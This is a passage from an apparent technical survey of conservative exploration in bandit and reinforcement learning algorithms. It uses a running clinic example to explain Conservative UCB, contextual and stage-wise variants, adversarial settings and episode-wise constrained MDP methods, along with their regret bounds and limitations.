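The left side of the constraint minus the right side is the exploration budget, the margin that the learner has built up and can risk on uncertain actions. Each patient on the standard treatment adds $0.60 - 0.54 = 0.06$ to the budget, which is $\alpha\mu_0$. Each patient on a treatment that never works takes away 0.54. So if a new treatment might be worthless, nine patients on the standard treatment pay for one experiment, and the tenth patient can have the new treatment. In general it takes $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ baseline rounds, so a clinic that will give up only 1% must treat 99 patients in the standard way first. (In an MDP the bookkeeping is harder. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that following the baseline there may not add to the budget straight away.)

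The clinic cannot calculate its true budget, because it doesn't know how well the new treatments work. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a lower bound on the budget instead. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB would.
2. It works out the lowest plausible budget after playing that arm. Past baseline rounds count at $\mu_0$. Past plays of the new arms, and the proposed play, count at those arms' current lower confidence bounds, or at 0 if a bound is negative.
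3. If the result is at least zero, it plays the optimistic arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The algorithm therefore uses optimistic estimates to choose which experiment to run and pessimistic estimates to decide whether it can run one without violating the baseline constraint. The confidence bounds hold in all rounds at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and whenever they hold, the learner satisfies the constraint.

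At first every new treatment has a lower bound of 0, so one patient in ten gets something new. As the lower bounds rise, the learner can try new treatments more often. Suppose one new treatment has produced 35 recoveries in 50 patients. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a confidence radius suited to success-or-failure outcomes, its lower bound is about 0.30. Another try now risks a shortfall of 0.24 instead of 0.54, so four standard patients are enough to offset it.

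The algorithm also recounts those 50 patients. It originally assumed that none of them would recover, and it now counts each as 0.30 of a recovery. This returns 15 recoveries to the budget, as much as 250 patients on the standard treatment would add. If the new treatment keeps working for 70% of patients, its lower bound passes 0.54 after about 440 tries, and from then on using it adds to the budget.

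### The price of caution

A cruder method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until it has saved enough to cover the worst-case regret of UCB over the whole run, then runs UCB without restriction. Since that regret is about $\sqrt{Kn}$ for $K$ new arms and $n$ rounds, the saving phase takes about $\sqrt{Kn}/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds. In the worst case, this phase multiplies the regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is about 17 for the clinic.

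Conservative UCB adds a cost instead of multiplying. With high probability its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is what ordinary UCB might lose anyway. The second is the price of caution.

The proof explains the form of the second term. It looks at the last round in which the learner played the baseline, when the budget must have been too low, and asks how large a deficit each new arm could have caused by then. If an arm is poor, its upper bound falls and the algorithm stops proposing it, which limits the damage. If an arm is good, the deficit grows at first because its lower bound is low, then shrinks as the bound rises. In both cases the deficit from arm $i$ is at most about

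$$\frac{6L}{\max\{\Delta_i,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_i\}},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the baseline and the best arm. The denominator is at least $\Delta_0/2$, so $K$ arms cause a total deficit of at most about $12KL/\Delta_0$. Each baseline round pays off $\alpha\mu_0$ of that deficit and costs $\Delta_0$ in regret. Multiplying these together cancels $\Delta_0$ and leaves $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$, apart from a constant.

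The learner often loses less reward to the constraint than in this worst case. If the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm and the other arms are clearly worse, the learner discards them quickly and loses little by playing the baseline. But if the designer makes $\alpha$ as small as $1/n$, the learner can do only a constant amount of exploration, however long it runs.

Wu and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. For any algorithm that satisfies the constraint in expectation, there is some set of average payoffs on which its expected regret is at least roughly

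$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{7.2}\right\}.$$

No algorithm can therefore avoid regret that grows as $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$. The proof uses the constraint only in the final round, so the bound holds even for a learner that is checked only once, at the end.

The two bounds grow in the same way, but their constants differ greatly. For the clinic over 10,000 patients with $\delta = 0.05$, the caution term in the detailed upper bound is about 12,700 lost recoveries, which is more than the number of patients. The corresponding term in the lower bound is about 1.

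Wu and colleagues ran simulations with a baseline whose average payoff was 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of unrestricted UCB. A version that had to estimate $\mu_0$ as it went did only slightly worse. An algorithm of Lattimore's that respects the constraint only in the last round had very low expected regret, because it could explore early. Enforcing the constraint in every round therefore adds regret in practice that the worst-case rates do not show.

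### When patients differ

A real clinic would consider each patient's age and test results. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2017) extended the constraint to linear bandits in which the available actions and their features change from round to round.

Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of feature weights that are plausible given the data. It proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then finds the plausible weights that make all its experimental actions so far, together with the proposed one, look worst. If its total payoff under those weights still satisfies the constraint, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the baseline. The analysis assumes that the baseline's expected payoff in each round is known and never falls below some positive level $r_l$.

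Kazerouni and colleagues proved that CLUCB follows the baseline in only a limited number of rounds, however long it runs. The price of caution is then a constant, whereas in Wu and colleagues' bound it grows with $\log n$. The dependence on $\alpha$ can be worse, though. The constant is proportional to

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha r_l\,(\Delta_l + \alpha r_l)},$$

apart from logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta_l$ is the least amount by which the baseline falls short of the best action. If the baseline might sometimes be optimal, $\Delta_l$ is zero and the price grows as $1/\alpha^2$. The constant is also enormous. With four features, $r_l = 0.6$, $\Delta_l = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and moderate noise, the theorem allows about 69 million baseline rounds.

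The results look much better in simulations. Kazerouni and colleagues gave CLUCB 100 actions with four features each, used the tenth-best action as the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB followed the baseline at first, for less time when $\alpha$ was larger, and then its regret per round approached that of the unrestricted algorithm. For every value of $\alpha$ they tried, CLUCB satisfied the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds, while the unrestricted algorithm broke it in a significant share of those rounds.

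They also designed a variant for a baseline whose payoff is unknown. It compares a lower bound on the learner's total payoff with an upper bound on the baseline's. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the constraint to learning from preferences, where the learner shows someone two options and observes which one they prefer. The number of fallback rounds in this setting also has a limit that does not depend on the length of the run.

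### How much of the caution is necessary?

These algorithms seem to play the baseline for so long mainly because they are uncertain about their own budget. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) ran a version of Conservative UCB that could check the true constraint instead of a lower bound, and its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB. Nearly all of the extra regret in that test therefore came from the learner's uncertainty about its budget rather than from the constraint itself.

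Garcelon and colleagues therefore changed how the learner values its past choices. Suppose the clinic has tried ten new treatments on ten patients each, with five or six recoveries every time. After so few tries, no treatment's recovery rate has a lower bound above zero, so Conservative UCB credits the learner with no recoveries from the 100 patients, even though the clinic has seen about 55. The clinic can put a lower bound on the total by allowing for luck in the overall count, without knowing which treatments are good. With $\delta = 0.05$, the researchers' formula gives a lower bound of about 20 recoveries.

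Their second change applies when the optimistic arm fails the check. Earlier algorithms then returned to the baseline, but the new one looks for the most optimistic arm among those that pass, so it can often gain information from a round that would otherwise have provided none. Garcelon and colleagues named the result CLUCB2, a name Kazerouni and colleagues had already used for their unknown-baseline variant.

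They tested a version for ordinary bandits on 70 random problems with ten arms, a million rounds and $\alpha = 0.05$, and reported results for the problem where it had the smallest advantage. The new valuation alone cut regret by 43%, the new selection rule alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. With 100-dimensional features, most of the 38% improvement came from the selection rule. On ratings from a joke-recommendation data set, where the algorithm had to learn a new user's taste, its regret was less than half of CLUCB's. They could not prove an improvement in the order of the regret, which for ordinary bandits is already close to the best possible.

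The clinic's directors may also review its record only periodically, say after every 100 patients. The clinic can then give the first ten patients a new treatment and the other 90 the standard one. Even if the new treatment never works, the clinic can expect 54 recoveries by the review. It runs no more experiments than under the nine-to-one rule but gets the results much sooner. Garcelon and colleagues proved that if reviews are far enough apart, the constraint adds nothing to their regret bound. If reviews can come at any time, the clinic must again satisfy the constraint at every step.

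An uncertain baseline can cause another kind of unnecessary caution. Suppose the clinic knows only that its standard treatment works for between 50% and 70% of patients, and it requires any new drug to be at least 90% as successful. If it is offered the same drug under a new name, it compares the new drug's lower bound, 50%, with 90% of the standard treatment's upper bound, 63%, and refuses. The new drug is certain to meet the requirement because the two success rates are identical, but the clinic has counted the same uncertainty twice. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by bounding the difference between the two actions directly.

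Cheng compared three versions in simulations with five features, 20 earlier observations and 200 rounds of learning. In one setting with $\alpha = 0.05$, a learner with separate bounds fell back on the baseline in 88.2% of rounds. Bounding the difference reduced this to 19.4%. Both versions fixed the value of each action when they chose it, so pessimistic early values counted against them permanently. A third version that also revalued past actions fell back in only 0.5% of rounds.

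The improvement depends on what the earlier data cover. When all 20 observations came from the baseline, the three figures were 94.1%, 91.8% and 12.1%, because a learner can infer little from baseline data about actions with different features. None of the constrained versions broke the constraint in any setting, while an unconstrained learner broke it in 16.4% of the episodes that started from baseline data only.

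### A limit in every round

All the rules so far let a learner build up a safety margin and then take a large risk. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, studied a stricter rule, under which every action's expected payoff must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. This would end all experiments in the clinic with four separate treatments, because the clinic would have to show that a new treatment had a success rate of at least 54% before using it, and it could only show this by using the treatment.

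The rule is workable when actions form a continuous range and each action's payoff is a weighted sum of its features, as with small adjustments to the doses in a combination of drugs. Data on one combination then help to estimate the payoffs of similar ones. Moradipari and colleagues' main algorithm, based on Thompson sampling, keeps a set of safe actions, whose payoffs are high enough under all plausible weights. It draws one plausible set of weights at random and plays the best safe action for them. If there are no safe actions, or the data do not yet cover every direction well enough, it plays the baseline with a small random change. The change is small enough that the expected payoff stays above the limit whatever the true weights are.

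The random changes make the fallback rounds informative. Moradipari and colleagues proved that the number of such rounds grows only as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, compared with a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for an earlier algorithm. As the limit tightens, the bound can grow as $1/\alpha^4$, so halving $\alpha$ can multiply the number of fallback rounds by 16. One factor of $1/\alpha^2$ arises because the permitted change is proportional to $\alpha$ and the information from each round grows with the square of the change. The other arises because the learner needs precision proportional to $\alpha$.

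In a simulation with two features, a baseline payoff of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit was 0.4. The algorithm's early actions had an expected payoff of about 0.475, and it stayed above the limit throughout the first 3,000 rounds. Later papers, including *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), apply the same rule to groups of learners.

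In a clinical trial, the rule would limit how much worse each patient's expected outcome can be, but a drug with a good average outcome can still injure someone who takes it. Moradipari and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that the rule would keep experimentation from harming any single patient.

### Neural networks

Payoffs are often not linear in any features the designer can list, and a neural network can learn more complicated patterns. But the algorithms above need reliable confidence bounds, which are hard to get for a network's predictions. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) presents two algorithms that don't need such bounds.

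Their first algorithm, C-SquareCB, predicts the cost of each of $K$ actions and picks one at random. The action with the lowest predicted cost gets most of the probability. Any other action $a$ gets

$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat{y}_a - \hat{y}_{\min})},$$

where $\hat{y}_a$ is its predicted cost, $\hat{y}_{\min}$ is the lowest predicted cost and $\gamma$ controls how much the learner explores. With four actions and $\gamma = 100$, an action that looks 0.1 more expensive than the best has a 7% chance, and one that looks 0.5 more expensive has a chance of about 2%.

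Before playing the chosen action, the algorithm adds up the predicted costs of its past experiments, the known costs of its baseline rounds and a safety margin for prediction errors. If the total might exceed $1+\alpha$ times the baseline's cost, it plays the baseline instead. The margin comes from a limit on the network's total prediction error, so the algorithm never needs a confidence bound for an individual prediction.

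The same $\alpha$ allows different failure rates depending on whether it limits costs or payoffs. If the clinic counts failures as costs, its baseline cost is 0.40, and $\alpha = 0.1$ allows a failure rate of 44%. Applied to recoveries, the same $\alpha$ allows a failure rate of 46%.

Deb and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT} + K/\alpha$, ignoring logarithms. The second term is $K/\alpha$ if the baseline is always worse than the best action by at least some fixed amount, but otherwise it can grow as $1/\alpha^2$. The bound for their second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces $T$ with the total loss of the best policy, which helps when good actions have very low losses. The proofs assume that the baseline's losses are known, that the network is wide enough and that no two inputs are identical. The proofs also use random perturbations of the network's output, which Deb and colleagues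 left out of the experiments because they made little difference.

The experiments turned six public classification data sets into bandit problems. The learner guessed a class and received a loss of 0.01 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative linear algorithm, and they kept to the constraint better than the same algorithms without the safety check. However, the baseline was an easy standard to meet because it always guessed the same class. With ten equally common classes, such a baseline has an average loss of about 0.90 per round, the same as random guessing, and $\alpha = 0.1$ allows the learner a loss of 0.99.

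### Payoffs that follow no fixed pattern

The results so far assume that the relation between actions and payoffs stays the same. In an adversarial bandit problem, payoffs can change in any way, as though an opponent who knew the algorithm had chosen them. A treatment that worked for the last thousand patients may fail for the next one, so past results no longer give a lower bound on the next payoff. The learner protects itself mainly by randomizing its choices.

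Wu and colleagues adapted their method to this setting, still assuming that the baseline's payoff is fixed. The learner follows a standard adversarial algorithm whenever its past payoffs would satisfy the constraint even if the next payoff were zero, and otherwise plays the baseline. A standard algorithm's regret after $t$ rounds is about $\sqrt{Kt}$, while the constraint permits a loss of $\alpha\mu_0 t$. The permitted loss exceeds the regret after about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ rounds, and until then the learner may have to keep returning to the baseline.

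Caution therefore adds a term of about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ to their bound instead of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, ignoring logarithms. For the clinic, these are 833 and 50. Wu and colleagues left open whether the adversarial problem is that much harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would reduce the added term.

A more demanding goal is to keep the total loss against the baseline almost constant, instead of letting it grow as a fraction of the baseline's payoff. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) explains that a result by Lattimore makes this impossible if the baseline is a single arm. A learner that loses only a constant amount against one arm must play that arm almost all the time, so it cannot detect when another arm becomes better, and its regret against the best arm can grow linearly. Like an earlier paper, *Prudent-Banker* avoids this problem by requiring a random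 baseline that plays every arm with probability at least some $q$, so that following the baseline produces data about every arm.

The algorithm mixes the baseline with an exploring algorithm, which it follows with probability $w$. At first $w$ is about $1/R$, where $R$ is a limit on the exploring algorithm's regret, so the expected loss against the baseline is about 1. Once the baseline has fallen behind by more than about $2R$, the learner must have gained on it during that phase, and the algorithm doubles $w$ and starts a new phase. For example, if the first three phases gain at least 1, 2 and 4, and the fourth loses at most about 8, the net loss is at most about 1.

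Delayed results can disrupt this scheme. If patients' outcomes arrive weeks late, the baseline may look worse on the available data than it really is, and the learner may take more risks too soon. Hu and colleagues call the losses not yet observed a "hidden debt". They raise the threshold for a new phase by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. Since $D$ isn't known in advance, the algorithm starts with a low guess and restarts with a higher one whenever the delays exceed it.

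The resulting regret against the best arm is of order $\sqrt{T/q} + \sqrt{D/q}$, and the loss against the baseline grows at most as $\log D$. Hu and colleagues proved that no algorithm this safe can do better by more than logarithmic factors. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) gives a related guarantee for learners that choose several arms at once. Their loss against the baseline grows logarithmically.

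In simulations with 100 arms and 50,000 rounds, Prudent-Banker's loss stayed close to the baseline's whether there were no delays, moderate delays or occasional very long ones. Conservative UCB came slightly closer to the best arm, but only because its default arm in that test happened to be the best one. The larger difficulty is that Prudent-Banker needs a random baseline, so a clinic would already have to be giving every treatment, including the untested ones, to some of its patients.

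### Where the guarantee is weakest

A guarantee relative to a bad baseline offers little protection. If the clinic's standard treatment works for only 20% of patients, the constraint guarantees a success rate of only 18%. The nine-to-one rule doesn't depend on how good the baseline is, so nine in ten early patients still get the standard treatment. Their chance of recovery is 50 percentage points lower than with the 70% treatment, compared with 10 points lower when the baseline is 60%.

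The rule also fails if payoffs can be negative. When the baseline loses 10 per round on average, 90% of its payoff is −9, so the baseline itself violates the constraint. The theorems therefore assume positive baseline payoffs.

The number of standard patients needed also depends on the worst possible payoff. The nine-to-one rule assumes that a new treatment cannot score below 0. If its average payoff might be −1,000, one try could reduce the budget by 1,000.54, and the clinic would need about 16,700 patients on the standard treatment to offset it. As with pessimism, this protection depends on the designer knowing that such a loss is possible. If the designer wrongly sets the minimum at 0, the rule will still allow a try after nine standard patients.

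A drifting baseline causes a different failure. Suppose bacteria become resistant and the standard treatment's success rate falls from 60% to 50%. Conservative UCB still records a gain of 0.06 for each patient given that treatment, although the clinic now falls 0.04 short of the 0.54 it promised. If the rate rises to 80% instead, a clinic that wants 90% of what the baseline would have achieved needs 0.72, but the learner's target is still 0.54. Estimating $\mu_0$ from the data does not solve the problem, because the estimate averages old results with new ones.

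The contextual algorithms allow the baseline's payoff to vary from one patient to the next but assume that the underlying weights never change. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* also assumes that the baseline's quality stays within fixed limits no matter how long the run lasts, and Cheng says that the experiments do not establish robustness to drifting parameters. Prudent-Banker copes with drift because it compares the learner's losses with what the baseline would have lost on the payoffs that actually occurred.

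Finally, good early results can permit a large loss later. Suppose the clinic has given the 70% treatment to 10,000 patients. Even when calculated from the treatment's lower confidence bound of about 0.66, the clinic's budget has grown by about 1,200 recoveries. The constraint would now allow the clinic to give a treatment that never works to some 2,200 patients in a row, and these would not be the patients who benefited earlier.

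In a stable clinic, Conservative UCB would stop using such a treatment after about a dozen failures, because the treatment's upper confidence bound would have fallen too low. That protection depends on repeated trials, so it doesn't help when a single action can do all the damage. With a budget of 1,200, the constraint would allow one action whose expected payoff might be as low as about −1,200.

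*SHPRR* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a search for the best arm. Repeatedly playing a good arm keeps refilling the budget, so the budget alone would let the learner sample forever, and the algorithm needs a separate limit on the number of tries. The per-round rule prevents the learner from saving any budget, but it carries a penalty that can grow as $1/\alpha^4$, and it works only when the learner can find out about risky actions by trying similar, safer ones.

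## How does the baseline guarantee extend to sequences of decisions?

The bandit guarantee relies on the clinic being able to return to its standard treatment and get the same results as before. In the clinic for chronic illness, a failed experiment can leave a patient in a condition where the standard drug works less well.

Suppose the clinic scores each month from 0 to 1, and patients in stable condition average 0.6 on the standard drug and stay stable. A new drug gives a stable patient one month worth 0.8, then leaves the patient in poor condition for ten months, during which the standard drug averages only 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the clinic must average at least 0.54. A bandit algorithm looks at one month at a time, so it would count the new drug as adding 0.26 to the exploration budget. But in each of the next ten months, the standard drug takes 0.24 out of the budget instead of adding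 the usual 0.06. After those ten months, the budget is 2.14 lower than it was before the new drug, and the clinic needs about 36 stable months on the standard drug to make that up.

### Choosing what to compare

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) considered several ways to restate the conservative constraint for an MDP. The simplest compares the long-run average reward of the learner's policies with that of the baseline. But a policy with a good long-run average can perform terribly in its first year, so a learner could satisfy this condition while its patients did badly.

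A much stricter condition would compare actual rewards, requiring the learner's total at every step to be at least $1-\alpha$ times what the baseline would have earned. No learner can guarantee this, because even the optimal policy can be unlucky. If the best drug works 70% of the time and the standard one 60%, and their results are independent, there is an 18% chance that in the first month the best drug fails and the standard one would have worked, which already violates the condition. To allow for luck, the condition would need slack that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$.

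Using expected rewards in the condition removes the effect of luck. However, if the expectation is taken over every way the learning process could have gone, the learner can't check the condition, because it observes only one run. It could simulate its own learning in an estimated model, but the simulation's error would grow with the length of the run.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore take the sequence of policies chosen so far, $\mu_t = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)$, as given, and ask what that sequence would earn on average if someone ran it again from the starting state $s$:

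$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s, \mu_t\Big] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s, \pi_b\Big].$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy. The condition has to hold at every $t$ with high probability. It counts the harm from learner's policies that tend to leave patients in poor health, but not the harm to patients who do badly by chance.

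### Testing a policy before running it

The first algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety test to UCRL2. The test evaluates UCRL2's optimistic policy in the least favourable MDP consistent with the data.

This gives a lower bound $g$ on the policy's average reward per step. Because the policy may start from a bad state, the algorithm uses $tg - \mathrm{sp}(h)$ as the lower bound on total reward over $t$ steps. The span, $\mathrm{sp}(h)$, is the largest difference the starting state can make to the total reward. For the standard drug in the example, the span is 3, because ten months at 0.3 instead of 0.6 lose 3 points. Over 100 months, the clinic can therefore expect at least 57 points from the standard drug whatever the patient's initial condition, compared with 60 for a patient who starts out stable.

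CUCRL2 adds up these lower bounds for the policies it has already run and the proposed policy, and compares the total with what the baseline could have earned. If the proposed policy passes, the algorithm runs it for a stretch. Otherwise it runs the baseline, which still provides data for its model of the MDP. UCRL2 does not fix the length of a stretch in advance, so CUCRL2 limits each one to at most one step longer than the last and tests the policy for that maximum length.

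Garcelon and colleagues proved that the regret of CUCRL2 grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, like that of UCRL2. But the number of steps spent on the baseline can also grow as $\sqrt{T}$, whereas for the bandit algorithms it grows at most logarithmically. The constants are again very large. For a run of a million steps with ten states, four actions, $\alpha = 0.1$, a baseline average of 0.6 and travel times of at most ten steps between states, one term in the upper bound on baseline steps is about 110 billion.

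The proof also needs a stronger assumption than UCRL2, which requires only that some policy leads from each state to every other. A pessimistic evaluation concerns one particular policy, which may be very slow to leave a bad state. The bound therefore depends on the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, and this must be finite. The clinic in the example breaks this assumption, since a stable patient on the standard drug never reaches the poor condition. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether conservative learners need it. Like UCRL2's guarantee, the theorem assumes that there are no traps.

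CUCRL2 was tested on a stock-ordering problem in which a manager orders items each month to meet random demand. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always satisfied the constraint, while UCRL2 violated it during a significant share of the first 15,000 steps. The tested version of CUCRL2 re-evaluated its past policies whenever it had a better model, which works better in practice but isn't covered by the regret proof.

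Their second algorithm is for problems with episodes of fixed length that all start from the same state. Each patient's course of treatment then works like one pull of a bandit arm, because a bad course can't affect the next patient. The number of episodes that use the baseline again grows only logarithmically.

### One bad course in ten

When episodes are separate, the designer can limit either the total loss or the loss in each episode. Suppose ten patients each receive a ten-month course, and the standard drug earns 6 points per course on average. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a cumulative constraint requires a total of 54 points from the ten patients. Nine standard courses supply 54, so the tenth patient can receive a course worth nothing. An episode-wise constraint requires an expected 5.4 points from every course.

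| Expected points | Patients 1–9 | Patient 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug for everyone | 6.0 each | 6.0 | 60 |
| Worst last course under the cumulative rule | 6.0 each | 0 | 54 |
| Worst case under the episode-wise rule | 5.4 each | 5.4 | 54 |

The two rules permit the same total loss, but the episode-wise rule spreads it evenly across episodes. As with the per-round rule for bandits, a learner can't carry over unused loss allowance for a later experiment. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the learner can still learn by following the baseline for part of each episode.

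### Mixing the baseline with an experimental policy

Their algorithm, StepMix, plans each episode as follows:

1. It computes an optimistic policy from the data so far.
2. It builds a series of candidates. Each follows the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy after that, with $h$ running from zero to the full length of the episode.
3. It calculates a lower bound on each candidate's value, meaning the expected total reward of an episode.
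4. It finds the candidate with the earliest switch whose lower bound meets the limit, and mixes it with the candidate that switches one step earlier.

Suppose the lower bound is 5.5 points if the clinic switches after seven months and 5.2 if it switches after six. The limit is 5.4, so StepMix follows the baseline for six months and the optimistic policy from month eight. In month seven it chooses the optimistic action with probability 1/3, because $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 5.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 5.2 = 5.4$. As the data improve, the lower bounds rise and the switch comes earlier. If no candidate's lower bound reaches the limit, the learner runs the baseline.

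Li and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm, EpsMix, which randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy before each episode and follows it throughout. If the optimistic policy might earn nothing, EpsMix can pick it with 10% probability, since $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 0 = 5.4$. Each patient's expected result meets the limit before the draw, but a patient who draws the optimistic policy may receive a worthless course. Among ten patients, there is a 65% chance that at least one draws it. This comes close to the cumulative rule, except that chance decides which patients bear the losses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy EpsMix selects can fall below the limit. StepMix also randomizes, but in the example its less favourable draw still has a lower bound of 5.2.

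Li and colleagues illustrate the episode-wise rule with a robot that must avoid any damage while it learns to walk. But like the per-round rule for bandits, this rule constrains only expected reward, so it can't rule out a damaging fall.

For StepMix and EpsMix, the constraint adds a fixed amount to the regret bound and leaves the part that grows with the number of episodes unchanged. In the bounds for earlier algorithms with episode-wise limits, the growing part is multiplied by the inverse of the safety margin. In ten trials on small random MDPs with five states and three steps, both StepMix and EpsMix approached the optimal policy without violating the constraint, while an unrestricted algorithm violated it early on. In a second test with four states, the earlier algorithm OptPess-LP used only the baseline policy.

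A clinic may have records of past treatment but no written policy. Li and colleagues proved that StepMix can start from a baseline learned from such records if there are enough of them. For ten patient conditions, four drugs, ten-month courses and past treatment that earned 6 points, the proof requires about 44 million recorded courses, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their five-state test, 5,000 were enough.

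Several recent papers apply similar ideas when harm is scored separately from reward. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) study a coin-flip rule like the one in EpsMix and show that the baseline's safety margin limits how often a new policy can be used. Suppose side effects may average at most 10 points per course, the baseline causes 9, and a new policy might cause 20. The clinic can use the new policy for only one course in eleven. If the baseline caused 5, the clinic could use the new policy for one course in three. Their algorithm therefore uses its first episodes to search for a safer baseline, while keeping to the limit, before trying to improve the results. They prove that no algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. As with EpsMix, the limit holds on average over the coin flip.

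*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) also mixes a safe policy with a candidate, and starts the candidate's weight at zero. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends episode-wise guarantees to problems with too many states to list, if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Its learner runs the baseline alone only when its estimate of the baseline's safety is too uncertain, which happens a logarithmic number of times.

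*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner return to the baseline mid-episode. Before each action, the algorithm adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and following the baseline from then on. If the total reaches the limit, the baseline takes over. In the clinic, this check would count the ten bad months that follow the new drug, which the bandit algorithm missed. The method relies on the baseline remaining safe in the states that exploration leads to.

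### How much must the learner save first?

*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a single calculation for both bandits and MDPs to determine how long a learner under the cumulative constraint must follow the baseline before it can explore freely.

Let $V_0$ be the baseline's value per episode and $\Delta_0$ the gap between it and the best policy. An ordinary, unrestricted algorithm typically has regret of at most about $C\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ episodes, where $C$ depends on the size of the problem. If it played the best policy every time, it would beat the conservative requirement by $\Delta_0 + \alpha V_0$ per episode. Its shortfall after $t$ episodes is therefore at most

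$$C\sqrt{t} - (\Delta_0 + \alpha V_0)\,t.$$

The first term is larger early on, but the second eventually overtakes it, so the shortfall has a maximum of $C^2/\big(4(\Delta_0+\alpha V_0)\big)$. Each baseline episode adds $\alpha V_0$ to the budget. The learner can cover the worst shortfall by following the baseline for

$$\frac{C^2}{4\,\alpha V_0\,(\alpha V_0 + \Delta_0)}$$

episodes, and after that it can run the ordinary algorithm with no further checks.

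The waiting time does not depend on how long the learner will run. In the clinic with three new treatments, $\alpha V_0 = 0.06$, $\Delta_0 = 0.1$ and $C^2$ is about 3 if we ignore constants and logarithms. The worst shortfall comes after about 29 experimental patients, and 78 standard patients are enough to cover it. BudgetFirst must cover the regret of the entire run, so it would need about 2,900 standard patients for a run of 10,000 patients.

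The calculation uses $\Delta_0$, which the learner usually doesn't know, so Yang and colleagues give a second algorithm that checks lower confidence bounds as it runs, much as Conservative UCB does. This second algorithm has a regret bound of the same order.

The argument also works in reverse. If every unrestricted algorithm must lose at least $\xi\sqrt{t}$ on some version of the problem, then a learner that explores must at some point face a shortfall of at least about $\xi^2/(\Delta_0 + \alpha V_0)$. It has to cover this with baseline episodes, and each of those costs $\Delta_0$ in regret. Apart from constants, its regret is therefore at least

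$$\max\left\{\xi\sqrt{T},\ \frac{\xi^2 \Delta_0}{\alpha V_0\,(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)}\right\}.$$

The second term shrinks to zero as the baseline approaches the best policy. For an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, $\xi^2$ is about $H^3SA$. With ten patient conditions, four drugs, ten-month courses, a best policy worth 7 points and a baseline worth 6, the second term is about 42,000 points, apart from a constant. The bandit clinic's equivalent is about 31 recoveries. Yang and colleagues' algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithms, while the term for caution in Garcelon and colleagues' episodic bound is larger by a factor of $SH^2$, or 1,000 in this example.

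The lower bound also helps show how the episode-wise rule affects regret. If $\kappa$ is the loss allowed per episode, the corresponding term in StepMix's bound is larger by a factor of $1 + \Delta_0/\kappa$. Li and colleagues describe the difference as a constant, but the factor grows as the designer tightens the limit. For the clinic, where $\kappa$ is 0.6, it is about 2.7. StepMix's bound also has further terms that increase with the number of states. Nobody has shown that the stricter rule requires this extra regret.

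### Judging a new policy from old data

CUCRL2 and StepMix test a policy by estimating how every action changes every state. That is impractical when states are continuous, as with blood pressure or the position of a car. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy collected. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a natural test before deployment and explains that it is easier than finding the best policy, because the data only need to cover the situations the tested policy would reach.

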